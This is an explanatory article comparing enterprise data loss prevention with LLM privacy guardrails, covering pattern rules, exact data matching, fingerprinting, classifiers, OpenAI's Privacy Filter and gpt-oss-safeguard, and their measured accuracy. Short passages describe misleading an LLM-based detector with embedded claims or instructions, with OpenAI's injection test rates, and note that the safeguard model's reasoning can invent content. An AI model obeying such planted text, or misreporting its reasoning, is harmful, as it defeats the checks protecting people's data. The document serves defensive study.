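# What enterprise data loss prevention experience predicts about LLM privacy guardrails

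## What are data loss prevention and LLM privacy guardrails?

Data loss prevention (DLP) uses software and surrounding procedures to inspect the data an organisation stores, uses or sends, and to raise an alert or stop the transfer when something breaks the organisation's policy. Companies use it to keep material such as customer records, card numbers and source code from people who should not have it. An LLM privacy guardrail does a related job for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It sits outside the main model and checks prompts, retrieved documents or answers for personal or confidential data, then allows, blocks or alters the text, or warns the user.

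Personal data, often called PII (personally identifiable information), identifies a person, either alone or combined with other information. Confidential data is any information an organisation wants to keep internal, such as deal terms or passwords, whether or not it concerns a person.

Companies have about two decades of experience with DLP and only a few years with guardrails, so it makes sense to look to DLP's record for what will go wrong with guardrails. How much of that record applies depends on how similarly the two tools work.

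### What DLP covers and where it looks

The Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body, defined DLP in its 2015 glossary by three states of data. Data at rest is in storage, such as on a file server or in a database. Data in motion is traveling across a network, as an email does. Data in use is whatever a person is working with on a device, where the risks are copying, pasting, printing, uploading and taking screenshots. The glossary also names two kinds of analysis, one of the content and one of the context of a transfer, meaning who started it, through what medium, when, and to whom. The IADC Lexicon's *Data Loss Prevention* gives a shorter definition that leaves out the three states but keeps the purpose of stopping sensitive data from crossing a security boundary.

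An organisation has to put the inspection somewhere, and there are four usual places:

- the endpoint, meaning software on the employee's own laptop or desktop
- the email gateway, which handles outgoing messages
- the web proxy, a server that relays employees' web traffic and can read what they upload
- the cloud service where the organisation keeps files or holds chats

Microsoft's DLP product, Purview, covers all of these. It inspects email, Windows and macOS devices, shared files, Teams messages, and browser and network traffic. Checking several places helps because an email gateway can't detect someone copying a file to a USB stick.

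### One email through a DLP system

Suppose an employee attaches a spreadsheet with 95 US Social Security numbers to an email and addresses it to someone outside the company (the number comes from a Microsoft example). The DLP system first extracts the text from the message and the attachment. This step can fail. *Predicting likelihood of legitimate data loss in email DLP* (Faiz, Arshad and colleagues, 2020) notes that a file in an unsupported format goes through unscanned.

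Detectors then search the extracted text for keywords, number patterns and other signs of sensitive content. The policy considers these findings along with the sender, recipient and destination, so a spreadsheet that might violate the policy when sent to an outside address could be ordinary business when sent to payroll. If the conditions match, Microsoft's options range from a pop-up tip that warns the sender, to a block that the sender can override by giving a reason, to a block with no override. The system can also quarantine stored files. Administrators can first run a new policy in simulation mode, which records matches without enforcing the policy.

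The match may also create an incident for a human reviewer. Faiz and colleagues studied three months of incidents from a large UK telecommunications company's email system. In their data, a reviewer sees the severity level, the policy that matched, the number of keyword matches, the recipients, and whether there was an attachment. An incident starts as new, can pass through triage and investigation, and ends as closed or as a false positive. The reviewer records whether data loss occurred and marks the outcome as training, malicious or non-breach.

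A second Microsoft guide, on handling alerts, describes much the same process. A reviewer can unblock the user if the alert is a false alarm. Real alerts get a priority and an owner, who investigates, decides on a remedy, and may refine the policy.

DLP systems vary considerably in how much of this happens before the data leaves. Microsoft describes blocks that take effect immediately. Faiz and colleagues describe DLP in its default form as an auditing system that collects records offline, so an email may have been sent long before anyone opens the incident.

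### One prompt through a guardrail

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who cannot get past an authorisation error and pastes the full error report into a chatbot. The report contains a live API key, which is in effect a password that one program uses to access another.

*The check on the prompt* runs before the model receives anything. In this case, a pattern rule matches the key, and the guardrail blocks the prompt and displays the reason. The engineer replaces the key with a placeholder, sends the prompt again, and gets useful debugging advice. The design by Desai and colleagues blocks prompts only for high-risk items, asks the user to confirm medium-risk prompts, and automatically replaces low-risk items with placeholders.

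*The check on retrieved documents* applies when the chatbot has access to company files. Software searches those files for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The engineer's question might pull in an internal manual that contains a different password. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, calls this check a retrieval rail. The rail can discard a passage or mask the sensitive part before the model receives it.

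*The check on the answer* runs after the model writes its reply and before the user sees it. Like the check on the prompt, it can reject the text or remove part of it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* also lists checks on the course of the conversation and on calls to outside tools, and describes checks on prompts and answers as the most common.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a production guardrail in the gateway through which PayPal's staff and applications reach outside models. Where a use case requires it, pattern rules and a detection model hosted by PayPal inspect the prompt inside the company's network. Depending on the policy for that use case, the gateway then blocks the prompt, masks the sensitive parts, or pseudonymises them by replacing each value with a realistic stand-in and restoring the original in the answer. If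 the check cannot finish, the gateway does not send the prompt. Sasidharan and colleagues note that these measures reduce exposure but do not guarantee protection, because detection is probabilistic.

PayPal's engineers call this layer "data loss prevention", and the two kinds of tool overlap in other products too. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) announced a prompt check as a feature of the company's existing DLP product. Microsoft's DLP can inspect what employees send to ChatGPT through the Edge browser. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* (2025) treats DLP as the first layer of a guardrail, with other controls on top. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) separates the two more sharply, describing organisational DLP as concerned with stored data and code repositories, not with the short-lived requests that programs send to a model. That seems too strong in general, given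 what Cloudflare, Microsoft and PayPal have built, though it may well hold for companies that have not extended their older DLP to this traffic.

### Accident, shortcut and theft

Sensitive data gets out in three ways that matter here. The division follows CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. (Infosecurity Magazine reported that the agency revised its longer guide on the subject in September 2026, adding material on AI and remote work.)

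An accident is a mistake that the person did not notice. CISA gives the example of a mistyped email address that sends a business document to a competitor. The engineer with the API key made the same kind of mistake. Accidents are the easiest cases for either tool. The text isn't disguised, and the person doesn't want to leak it, so a warning is often enough.

Other employees take shortcuts knowingly. CISA describes negligent insiders as people who generally know the policy and choose to ignore it. This includes plain carelessness, but the most relevant case for LLMs is the well-meaning employee who pastes in a customer file to meet a deadline. This employee already knows the policy, so a warning gives them no new information. They may click through it or turn to shadow AI, meaning AI tools that the employer has not approved or does not know about.

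Deliberate theft is the hardest kind of data loss to prevent. A thief can choose the channel, the timing and the form of the text, and can try again after a block. When a guardrail uses a language model as a detector, the thief can also add text that misleads the model. Cloudflare acknowledges that one of its models might misjudge a prompt containing a customer's home address if the prompt also includes a claim that the address is not PII. Desai and colleagues did not test attempts to get around their guardrail, and they treat accidental leakage as a separate problem from deliberate attack.

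The remedies also differ. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a research overview, suggests better training and procedures to prevent honest mistakes, and better engagement with workers to prevent negligence. A good record against accidents is therefore weak evidence that a tool will stop theft, and an accuracy figure means little unless readers know whether the test included mistakes, negligence or theft.

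### How to measure accuracy

Research on both tools often uses the same four measures. The table shows invented results for a tool that inspects 10,000 messages, of which 100 are truly sensitive.

| | Tool flags it | Tool lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of sensitive items that the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of inspected items that are sensitive, here 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are sensitive, here 90 of 585, or about 15%.

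So a tool that catches nine in ten sensitive messages and wrongly flags only one harmless message in twenty still produces alerts that are mostly false. The harmless messages outnumber the others by 99 to 1, and a small share of a very large number is still large. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Precision therefore depends on where the tool runs as well as on the tool. Desai and colleagues tested their guardrail on several sets of prompts, including a synthetic one in which about 60% were unsafe. At that base rate, the invented tool above would reach 96% precision unchanged. Precision on a test set where half the prompts contain secrets is a poor guide to precision in an office where one in a hundred does.

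Incident records from a live system can be used to calculate precision but not recall, because they leave out emails that the system never flagged. In the partly synthetic data that Faiz and colleagues used, 852 of the 8,117 email incidents were real data loss, a precision of about 10%.

A tool's catch rate also depends on whether it is counted per passage or per prompt. *LLM-Redactor* uses a benchmark of 1,300 prompts with 4,014 marked sensitive passages, roughly three per prompt. If a tool catches 90% of passages and its misses are independent, it catches all three in about 73% of prompts with three passages. Which figure is the better measure depends on whether one leaked passage is enough to do the harm.

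### What makes the comparison uncertain

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the main difference from older applications is that people can type anything into a prompt. DLP can often rely on a file's location or sensitivity label, but a paragraph that an employee has pasted or retyped from that file may carry neither. The content is also harder to judge. Sasidharan and colleagues point out that whether a date or a number is sensitive can depend entirely on the sentence around it, and *LLM-Redactor* includes prose that identifies a person without naming them. Still, this is a difference of degree, because emails are also free text and DLP has had to handle them from the start. Its record on email is therefore probably a better guide to guardrails than its record on stored files.

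A guardrail also has less time than a DLP system, because the person who sent the prompt is waiting for an answer. Cloudflare designed its prompt check around models that it expected to respond in about a second or less. A DLP system can let a doubtful email through and leave the incident for a reviewer. A guardrail can also log a doubtful prompt for later review (Cloudflare's and PayPal's both keep records), but by then the text has reached the provider, where it may be copied further. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) counts application logs and monitoring traces as additional copies that a company must protect and eventually delete. To prevent the disclosure, software has to decide doubtful cases immediately or return them to the user.

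The difference with the least precedent in DLP is that the recipient is a model. An email arrives as the sender wrote it, and a DLP policy can check whether the address is inside or outside the company. A model can reword what it receives, combine it with retrieved documents, and infer things that no single passage states, so sensitive text may first appear in its answer to the employee. In Cloudflare's example, a prompt asks for a named woman's address and date of birth. The prompt itself contains almost no sensitive information, so Cloudflare classifies the request by its intent and lets the employer decide who may make it. An employer might allow it for human resources but not for marketing.

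## How do the tools decide that a text is sensitive?

DLP systems and guardrails rely on six main kinds of detector, and most products combine several of them. The detectors differ mainly in what they compare a text with, which might be a number format, the company's own records or a written policy. To see the differences, suppose an employee sends a chatbot this invented prompt:

> Draft an email to our customer Priya Raman. Her Visa card 4485 3647 3952 7352 didn't go through, so ask her for another one. Don't mention that we're merging with Halden Freight, because we only announce it on 14 May.

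The company would want to protect the card number, the customer's name and the unannounced merger.

### Patterns, checksums and nearby keywords

The simplest detector searches for text in a fixed format. An administrator writes the format as a regular expression, which is a template for a string of characters. Cloudflare's *PII detection*, which documents a check on prompts, gives the example `EMP-[0-9]{6}`, which matches employee numbers such as EMP-482910.

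Card numbers need more than a template, because long strings of digits are common in business text. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, which defines one of the rules in the company's DLP product, accepts 14 to 19 digits and then applies a checksum called the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds everything up, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. The card number in the prompt comes from a sample test command in Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*, and the check on it runs like this:

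| Digit | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 80, so the number passes. If the last digit were 3, the total would be 81 and the number would fail.

A random 16-digit number passes the check one time in ten, because whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the total to a multiple of 10. If a retailer uses random 16-digit order numbers, about 1,000 of every 10,000 will pass. Some other numbers, such as the IMEI serial numbers of mobile phones, use the same checksum, so every valid one passes. Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised the method in the 1950s to catch typing errors, which it does well, and not to identify payment card numbers.

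Microsoft's rule therefore also looks at the surrounding text. It reports high confidence if there is a card-related keyword or an expiry date within 300 characters of the number, and low confidence if there is only the number. "Visa" is on the keyword list, so the prompt about Priya Raman gets high confidence. If the employee had written "her card" instead, the rule would probably have reported low confidence, because the list has "credit card" and "card number" but not "card" alone. The list also includes "reference number", so an order number that happens to look like a card could get high confidence on an ordinary invoice. (The rule skips numbers that banks reserve for testing, so an administrator who tries it out with one of those will see no alert.)

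When a format has no checksum, the tools rely mainly on nearby keywords. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* gives the rule for Argentine identity numbers, which have eight digits separated by periods. The number counts as a match only if a keyword appears within 250 characters of it, and one accepted keyword is simply "identity".

The same guide recommends requiring about five to ten matches for high-confidence patterns and 20 or more for low-confidence ones. These thresholds suit a leaked customer list, but a prompt with one card number would fall below both. A company that copies its email thresholds to a chatbot may therefore miss the small disclosures that people make in prompts.

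Patterns can't detect information that lacks a predictable form, such as discussion of a merger. An administrator could add "Halden Freight" as a keyword, but the tool would then also flag every routine message about that company, and its settings file would contain the name of a company involved in a secret deal.

### Exact data matching

Exact data matching checks whether a number matches the card number of one of the company's customers, rather than whether it looks like a card number. The comparison uses hashes. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string, always gives the same output for the same input, and is impractical to run backwards.

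Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes the process, which goes roughly as follows for the invented prompt:

1. The company exports a table of customers, with columns such as card number, first name and surname.
2. Software hashes every value and uploads only the hashes. The table can have up to 100 million rows, and the company can refresh it daily.
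3. When someone sends a text, an ordinary pattern rule finds anything that looks like a card number.
4. The system hashes that number and looks for the result among the stored hashes.
5. If there is a match, the system hashes the nearby words too, and checks whether they match other fields such as "Priya" and "Raman".

The software mixes a random value, called a salt, into the input before hashing it. Some of the data has few possible values. A US Social Security number, for example, has nine digits, so someone who stole unsalted hashes could try all billion combinations and recover the originals. The salt prevents this as long as the thief doesn't also obtain it.

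Exact matching nearly eliminates accidental matches on long numbers. 10<sup>15</sup> different 16-digit strings pass the Luhn check, so if a company stores a million card numbers, a random passing string has a one in a billion chance of being among them. Short fields can still match by accident. Microsoft's sample table includes a customer named Oscar Ward, and a hospital with that name in its table would get an alert for every mention of a hospital ward if it matched on surnames alone. *Exact data matching*, from another DLP vendor, Trellix, makes the same point and recommends matching two or more fields of one record, such as a name and a Social Security number.

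The method misses data that isn't in the table, such as the details of a customer who signed up after the last refresh or a person who appears only in a supplier's files. It also depends on the pattern rule in step 3. Microsoft requires the main field to have a format that an existing rule can find, so Priya Raman's name would count as supporting evidence next to her card number but wouldn't start a search by itself. The method can't detect the merger, because it isn't a value in a customer record.

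### Document fingerprinting

Fingerprinting looks for copied passages, so it can protect prose such as a contract or a deal memo. The company registers the document in advance, and software splits the text into overlapping sequences, hashes them, and keeps some of the hashes. It later compares these with hashes from outgoing text.

Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, calls the overlapping sequences "shingles" and defines two measures of overlap. The more useful one here is containment, the share of document $A$'s shingles that also occur in document $B$:

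$$c(A,B) = \frac{|S(A) \cap S(B)|}{|S(A)|}$$

$S(A)$ is the set of shingles in $A$. Suppose the protected document contains this sentence:

*The board approved merging with Halden Freight at ninety euros per share.*

It has 12 words and therefore ten three-word shingles, from "the board approved" to "euros per share". Now someone sends a version with one word changed:

*The board approved merging with Halden Freight at eighty euros per share.*

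The change removes three of the ten shingles, "Freight at ninety", "at ninety euros" and "ninety euros per". The other seven remain, so containment is 70%. In general, changing one word affects as many shingles as there are words in a shingle. Longer shingles reduce coincidental matches but make the method more sensitive to small edits.

The invented prompt shares only two three-word sequences, or shingles, with the protected sentence: "merging with Halden" and "with Halden Freight". These make up 20% of the sentence's shingles, but they would be only about 0.2% of those in a protected memo of 1,000 words. Microsoft lets administrators set the threshold for a partial match from 30% to 90%, so the prompt would pass undetected at any setting.

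The direction of the comparison matters for prompts. If an employee pastes one paragraph of a long memo, only a small share of the memo appears in the prompt, but nearly all of the prompt comes from the memo. Broder's formula gives a high score in this case if $A$ and $B$ are swapped, and a low score if they are not.

Storing every hash would take more space than the documents themselves, so software keeps a subset. An older approach kept every hash divisible by some fixed number, but this can leave long stretches of text with no stored hash. *Winnowing*, by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, avoids these gaps by keeping the smallest hash in every window of consecutive hashes. It works with characters instead of words and first removes spaces, punctuation and capitalization. If each sequence has $k$ characters and each window has $w$ hashes, the method always detects any shared passage of at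 least $w + k - 1$ characters and ignores anything shorter than $k$.

With sequences of 50 characters and windows of 100, for example, it would catch any copied passage of at least 149 characters, or about 25 words, while storing roughly one hash in 50. A smaller window would catch shorter copies but require more storage. The phrase that the prompt shares with the memo has 24 characters without spaces, which is too short to be caught with these settings.

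Microsoft's product mainly applies fingerprinting to blank forms. A company uploads an empty patent application, and the system recognises filled-in copies by the wording they all share. The template needs at least 256 characters, and the method doesn't work on password-protected files or files that contain only images.

Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013), in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, found that rewording a text can prevent a match, and that fingerprinting a whole document includes its harmless parts, so a standard legal disclaimer can trigger an alert wherever it appears. Their alternative builds sequences that may skip words, sorts the words in each sequence so that order doesn't matter, and leaves out the non-confidential sections. This tolerates more editing than ordinary shingles do, but it still relies on matching words, so it can miss an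 employee's description of a deal from memory if it uses few of the memo's words.

### Classifiers that label a whole text

Developers train a text classifier on texts that people have labelled as sensitive or harmless, adjusting the model until its labels mostly match the human labels. The classifier then gives each new text one score for the whole text, which the system compares with a threshold.

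In a simple version, each word has a weight $w_i$, and the model adds the weights to a starting value $b$ and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum w_i)}}$$

Suppose training on deal documents produced a starting value of −4 and weights of 2.5 for "merging", 1.0 for "announce" and zero for the other words in the prompt. The sum is −0.5, which gives a probability of about 38%. The tool would flag the prompt if the threshold were 30% but not if it were 50%. Modern classifiers replace the word weights with a neural network that accounts for word order and context, but they still compare a score with a threshold.

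Such a classifier could detect the merger even though nobody has registered the deal in advance, which none of the earlier methods can do. However, it doesn't show which words are sensitive, so the system can block the prompt or warn the employee but can't mask those words. It also has no direct access to the company's policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier infers the policy from similarities among the labelled examples, so changing the policy means labelling new data and retraining. This makes it a poor fit for secrets that change often, since a model trained on last year's deals may learn to detect deal language but can't learn from them which deals are still secret.

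### Token classifiers and OpenAI's Privacy Filter

A token classifier labels each piece of a text separately, so it can locate the sensitive parts. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. OpenAI released a detailed example in April 2026 called Privacy Filter, a free model that companies can run on their own machines. OpenAI (2026) lists eight categories:

- names of private individuals
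- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web addresses
- dates
- account numbers, including card numbers
- secrets such as passwords and API keys

For each of its eight categories, the model has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle, or end of a sensitive passage, or as the whole passage. One more label for ordinary text makes 33 output classes. "Priya" should get the label for the beginning of a private name and "Raman" the label for the end of one.

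The model has eight layers. In each one, a token's internal representation can draw on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it, an attention window of 257 tokens including the token itself. Chatbots normally use only the preceding text because they predict what comes next. A detector benefits from using both sides because the clue may come after the sensitive text, as in "442 222 47571 is my home landline number". OpenAI started with a model that predicted the next token, replaced its output stage with one that predicts the 33 labels, let it use text in both directions, and trained it again on labelled examples.

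Each layer passes information along, so over eight layers it can travel beyond one window, up to 8 × 128, or 1,024, tokens in each direction. The model accepts inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so in a long document most of the text cannot affect a given label. OpenAI tested the effect of distance with prompts in which the user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data contained too few such cases, but beyond 1,024 tokens the model's design seems to prevent it from connecting the word to the number.

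Choosing the most probable label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities for the labels of a private name:

| | Begins a name | Ends a name | Whole name | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Raman | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The highest-scoring label for "Priya" is "whole name" and for "Raman" is "ends a name", but this combination is invalid because a name can't end without having begun. Privacy Filter therefore scores complete sequences of labels and allows only valid ones, using a standard technique called Viterbi decoding. In this simplified case, "begins, ends" scores 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, while "whole name, ordinary text" scores 0.45 × 0.35 ≈ 0.16, so the model marks the full name as one passage.

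The decoder also has six settings that make some sequences more or less likely. An administrator who wants higher recall can make the decoder more likely to start and continue a sensitive passage, and less likely to stay in ordinary text. If a rare surname has a 60% chance of being ordinary text and a 40% chance of being a name, the decoder leaves it visible at neutral settings. Halving the weight of ordinary text reduces 0.6 to 0.3, which is below 0.4, so the software masks the surname. The same setting also masks more harmless words, while the opposite adjustment favours precision.

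The model takes fairly little compute to run. It has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 50 million of them for each token, and it labels the whole text in a single pass. OpenAI reports that it can run on a laptop or in a web browser, so a company can check a prompt before it leaves the employee's device.

Context lets the model treat a private person differently from a public figure, which pattern matching can't do. But in OpenAI's synthetic tests, the model's detection of phone numbers depended heavily on explicit clues. It found 92% of the numbers when a clue such as "my home landline" came first, and 32% when the number stood alone.

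Privacy Filter has no category for business secrets. OpenAI's announcement of the model includes a sample email about a product launch. The filter masks the names, the phone number, a project file number and the launch date, but leaves the statement that there will be a launch. OpenAI defines the date category to cover only dates that identify a private person, so the filter arguably should have left the launch date too. In the prompt about Priya Raman, the filter would probably mask her name and card number, and perhaps 14 May, but leave "we're merging with Halden Freight" intact.

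To fix this, a company would have to label its own examples and train the model further, because the categories are part of the trained model and can't be changed by editing a list. OpenAI has done this internally to separate private addresses from public ones, such as that of an official state residence.

### A language model with a written policy

The newest of the six methods gives a language model a written policy and the text to check, and has it judge whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. OpenAI built it mainly for content moderation, but suggests that developers can use it to apply other policies too.

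For the invented prompt, the policy might forbid sharing "mergers, acquisitions or financing that the company has not yet made public". A capable model should flag the last sentence, because the employee wrote that the announcement is still to come. The model doesn't need examples of past deals or a copy of the memo. If the policy changes, an administrator can edit its wording without training anything.

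The method still depends on the information the model is given. If the employee had written only "we're merging with Halden Freight", the model couldn't tell whether the deal was secret or already public. The company could add a list of secret deals to the policy, but anyone who can read the policy could then read the list. The company would also have to keep the list up to date, since the same sentence becomes harmless on 14 May.

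The main practical problems are computing power and delay. gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and it generates its reasoning one token at a time before reaching a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. OpenAI uses a related model internally, and in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total computing power. To limit this, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to the larger model. Sometimes it runs the check in the background while the user continues, which would be too late to keep a confidential prompt from an outside provider.

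A written policy also doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it correctly. When OpenAI gave the larger version several moderation policies at once, the model got every policy right in 46% of cases. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the model. The written reasoning helps a reviewer understand a verdict, but it isn't a reliable audit record because it can include invented content, even about what the policy requires.

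The text under inspection can also mislead the model, for instance by giving it instructions. OpenAI tested this by using the models as chatbots, which is not their intended role, and trying to get them to disobey an earlier instruction. The attempts failed 73% of the time with the larger version and 51% with the smaller one. A Luhn check has plenty of faults, but instructions in the text can't change its result.

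### What each method catches in the prompt

The table shows what each method should catch in the invented prompt, judging by its design. Individual products will vary.

| Method | Card number | Customer's name | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, checksum and keywords | Yes | No | No |
| Exact data matching | Yes, if it is in the company's table | Yes, if it is in the same record as the card | No |
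| Document fingerprinting | No | No | No, because the prompt copies too little of the memo |
| Whole-text classifier | Only as part of a flag on the whole prompt | Only as part of a flag on the whole prompt | Perhaps, if it resembles the training examples |
| Token classifier (Privacy Filter) | Yes | Yes | No, though it may mask the date |
| Language model with a policy | Probably | Probably | Probably, because the prompt states that the deal is unannounced |

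A tool can correctly detect personal data that a company doesn't need to block. Most emails to customers contain a customer's name, and the company may be willing to let its approved chatbot receive those names. Cloudflare warns that blocking every prompt with any detected personal data will cause many false alarms, because names, dates and places are common in normal conversation. It advises administrators to select only the categories of data they need.

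### What guardrails took over from DLP

Guardrails use pattern matching in almost the same form as data loss prevention tools do. Cloudflare lets administrators combine regular expressions with a named-entity model, a type of token classifier that finds names of people, places and similar items. PayPal's gateway, described in the previous section, also pairs pattern rules with a detection model. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a design for a program that sits between the user and the chatbot, runs its regular expressions first and gives the remaining text to a named-entity model. Later detectors skip any string that a pattern has already matched, which prevents two detectors from replacing the same text. However, if an overly broad pattern gives a string the wrong label, no later detector can correct it.

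*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes a tool for English and Russian documents that similarly combines two existing detection models with checksum rules for bank card, international bank account and national identity numbers. The tool leaves company register numbers visible to avoid masking too much. This is reasonable when protecting personal data, but in a merger agreement the register number would identify the other company even if the tool masked its name.

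Token classifiers also derive partly from DLP. Microsoft's DLP product already includes detectors for people's names, physical addresses and medical terms, and it uses machine learning to classify whole items. Privacy Filter goes further, with a language model that uses context to separate private information from public information of the same type.

Exact data matching and fingerprinting seem to have carried over less. Cloudflare's documentation for its prompt check lists only the named-entity model and regular expressions. The closest equivalent to fingerprinting is in SafeGPT, where Desai and colleagues add a stage that compares a prompt's meaning with a map of concepts and relationships drawn from internal documents. This stage could connect a reworded description of a project to the original, which matching hashes can't do. But it loses the main advantage of hashes, that a match proves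 the text shares wording with a protected document. In SafeGPT's tests, many false alarms came from harmless mentions of internal project names.

Older DLP methods have no real equivalent to applying a written policy with a language model. Because the model is slow, a company is likely to place it behind faster detectors, as OpenAI does, and it can then find only what those detectors forward. If the first detector forwards 80% of sensitive prompts and the language model recognises 95% of those, together they catch 76%. OpenAI therefore tunes its first-stage classifiers for high recall and uses the larger model to remove the false alarms. A pattern rule would be a bad first stage for the merger example because it would never forward that sentence.

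## How accurate are the detectors on real workplace text?

Most published accuracy figures come from comparing a detector's output with a benchmark, a fixed set of texts in which someone has already marked the sensitive parts. A company will run the detector on its own emails, reports and prompts, which may look quite different. DLP researchers met this problem well before language model guardrails existed.

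### A DLP classifier on unfamiliar text

In *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention*, Hart, Manadhata and Johnson (2011) trained whole-text classifiers to separate an organisation's sensitive documents from its public ones. Companies rarely share confidential documents with researchers, so the study used some that had already leaked through WikiLeaks and other archives, along with public documents.

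This training covered only the organisation's own documents, but staff also handle a lot of outside text, such as news articles and personal messages. When Hart and colleagues tested the classifier on documents unrelated to the organisation, it wrongly flagged too many of them as sensitive.

They called their correction "supplement and adjust". They first added unrelated documents, such as encyclopedia articles, to the training data as harmless examples. This left far more harmless examples than sensitive ones, which biases a classifier toward labeling everything harmless, so they adjusted its threshold to flag more documents. The final classifier missed fewer than 3% of sensitive documents in every test, and fewer than 1% of its alerts were false.

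These are very good results, although precision would be lower wherever secrets are rarer than in the test. The test documents also came from a handful of organisations, and most were probably much longer than a typical prompt. The failure before the correction seems a better guide to how guardrails will perform than the final numbers, because good accuracy on documents like the training set was a poor predictor of how the classifier would treat anything else.

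### Privacy Filter on benchmarks

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, the token classifier described in the previous section, makes a good comparison because OpenAI published detailed results and outsiders have since run their own tests. Most of these tests report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

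F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A tool with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, although the plain average of the two is 0.50.

OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six European languages, when each token is scored separately. The score is 0.926 when a detection counts only if it marks exactly the right passage.

OpenAI used simple rules to remove some doubtful labels before calculating those scores. It then had GPT-5.4 review passages that the filter had flagged but the benchmark hadn't labelled. The model judged about 10,000 of them to be personal data, and human reviewers who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with all of them. No longer counting those passages as errors raised the token score to 0.974.

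OpenAI corrected the score for some apparent false alarms but not for any apparent misses. It also tried having a model review the labelled passages that the filter had missed, but the model agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged. A model from the GPT-5 family had also labelled some of the filter's training data, so the filter and its reviewer may share some biases.

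The filter did worse on program code. On CredData, a collection of code files containing strings that look like passwords and keys, it found 96.5% of the tokens in real credentials, but its precision was about 75%, so about one in four of the tokens it flagged was harmless. OpenAI says that sample credentials, hashes and other random-looking strings can cause such errors. A programmer who pastes code into a chatbot would probably leak few keys but get a fair number of unnecessary warnings.

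### Legal and medical questions

The largest drop in OpenAI's results came on SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations. The filter's F1 was 0.545, with precision of 0.414 and recall of 0.795. After OpenAI trained the filter on 10% of the SPY training data, F1 rose to 0.962.

Part of this gap comes from a difference in labelling rules. SPY counts information as personal data only if it concerns the person asking the question. Take this invented example:

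> I'm Dana Fox. My doctor, Alan Reyes, has stopped returning my calls.

SPY's rule would label only Dana Fox. The filter's rules cover private individuals in general, so it would probably flag Alan Reyes too, and the benchmark would count that as a false alarm. The filter also misses some of the unusual types of account number in SPY, which lowers recall, but those misses look more like ordinary detection failures.

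Training on just 1% of the data, probably dozens of texts, raised the filter's precision from 0.414 to 0.888. The filter probably learned whose names to ignore, since so few texts seem unlikely to have made it twice as good at recognising names. A company that also wants to protect doctors and witnesses might be better off with the untrained version, despite its much lower precision.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an independent test on 32 benchmarks, complicates this explanation. Uppala trained a different model, XLM-RoBERTa, on up to 3,592 of SPY's medical questions, and the model reached an F1 of only 0.477. If the labelling rule were easy to learn, that model should have done better too. The two experiments used different models and scoring, and it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

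### Clues near the sensitive value

The filter depends on explicit clues for other categories too, not just phone numbers. OpenAI generated about 1,200 short English examples with the clue before the value, about as many with the clue after it, and 1,200 with only the value. The table shows recall for some of the categories.

| | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |
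| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account numbers | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Passwords and keys | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

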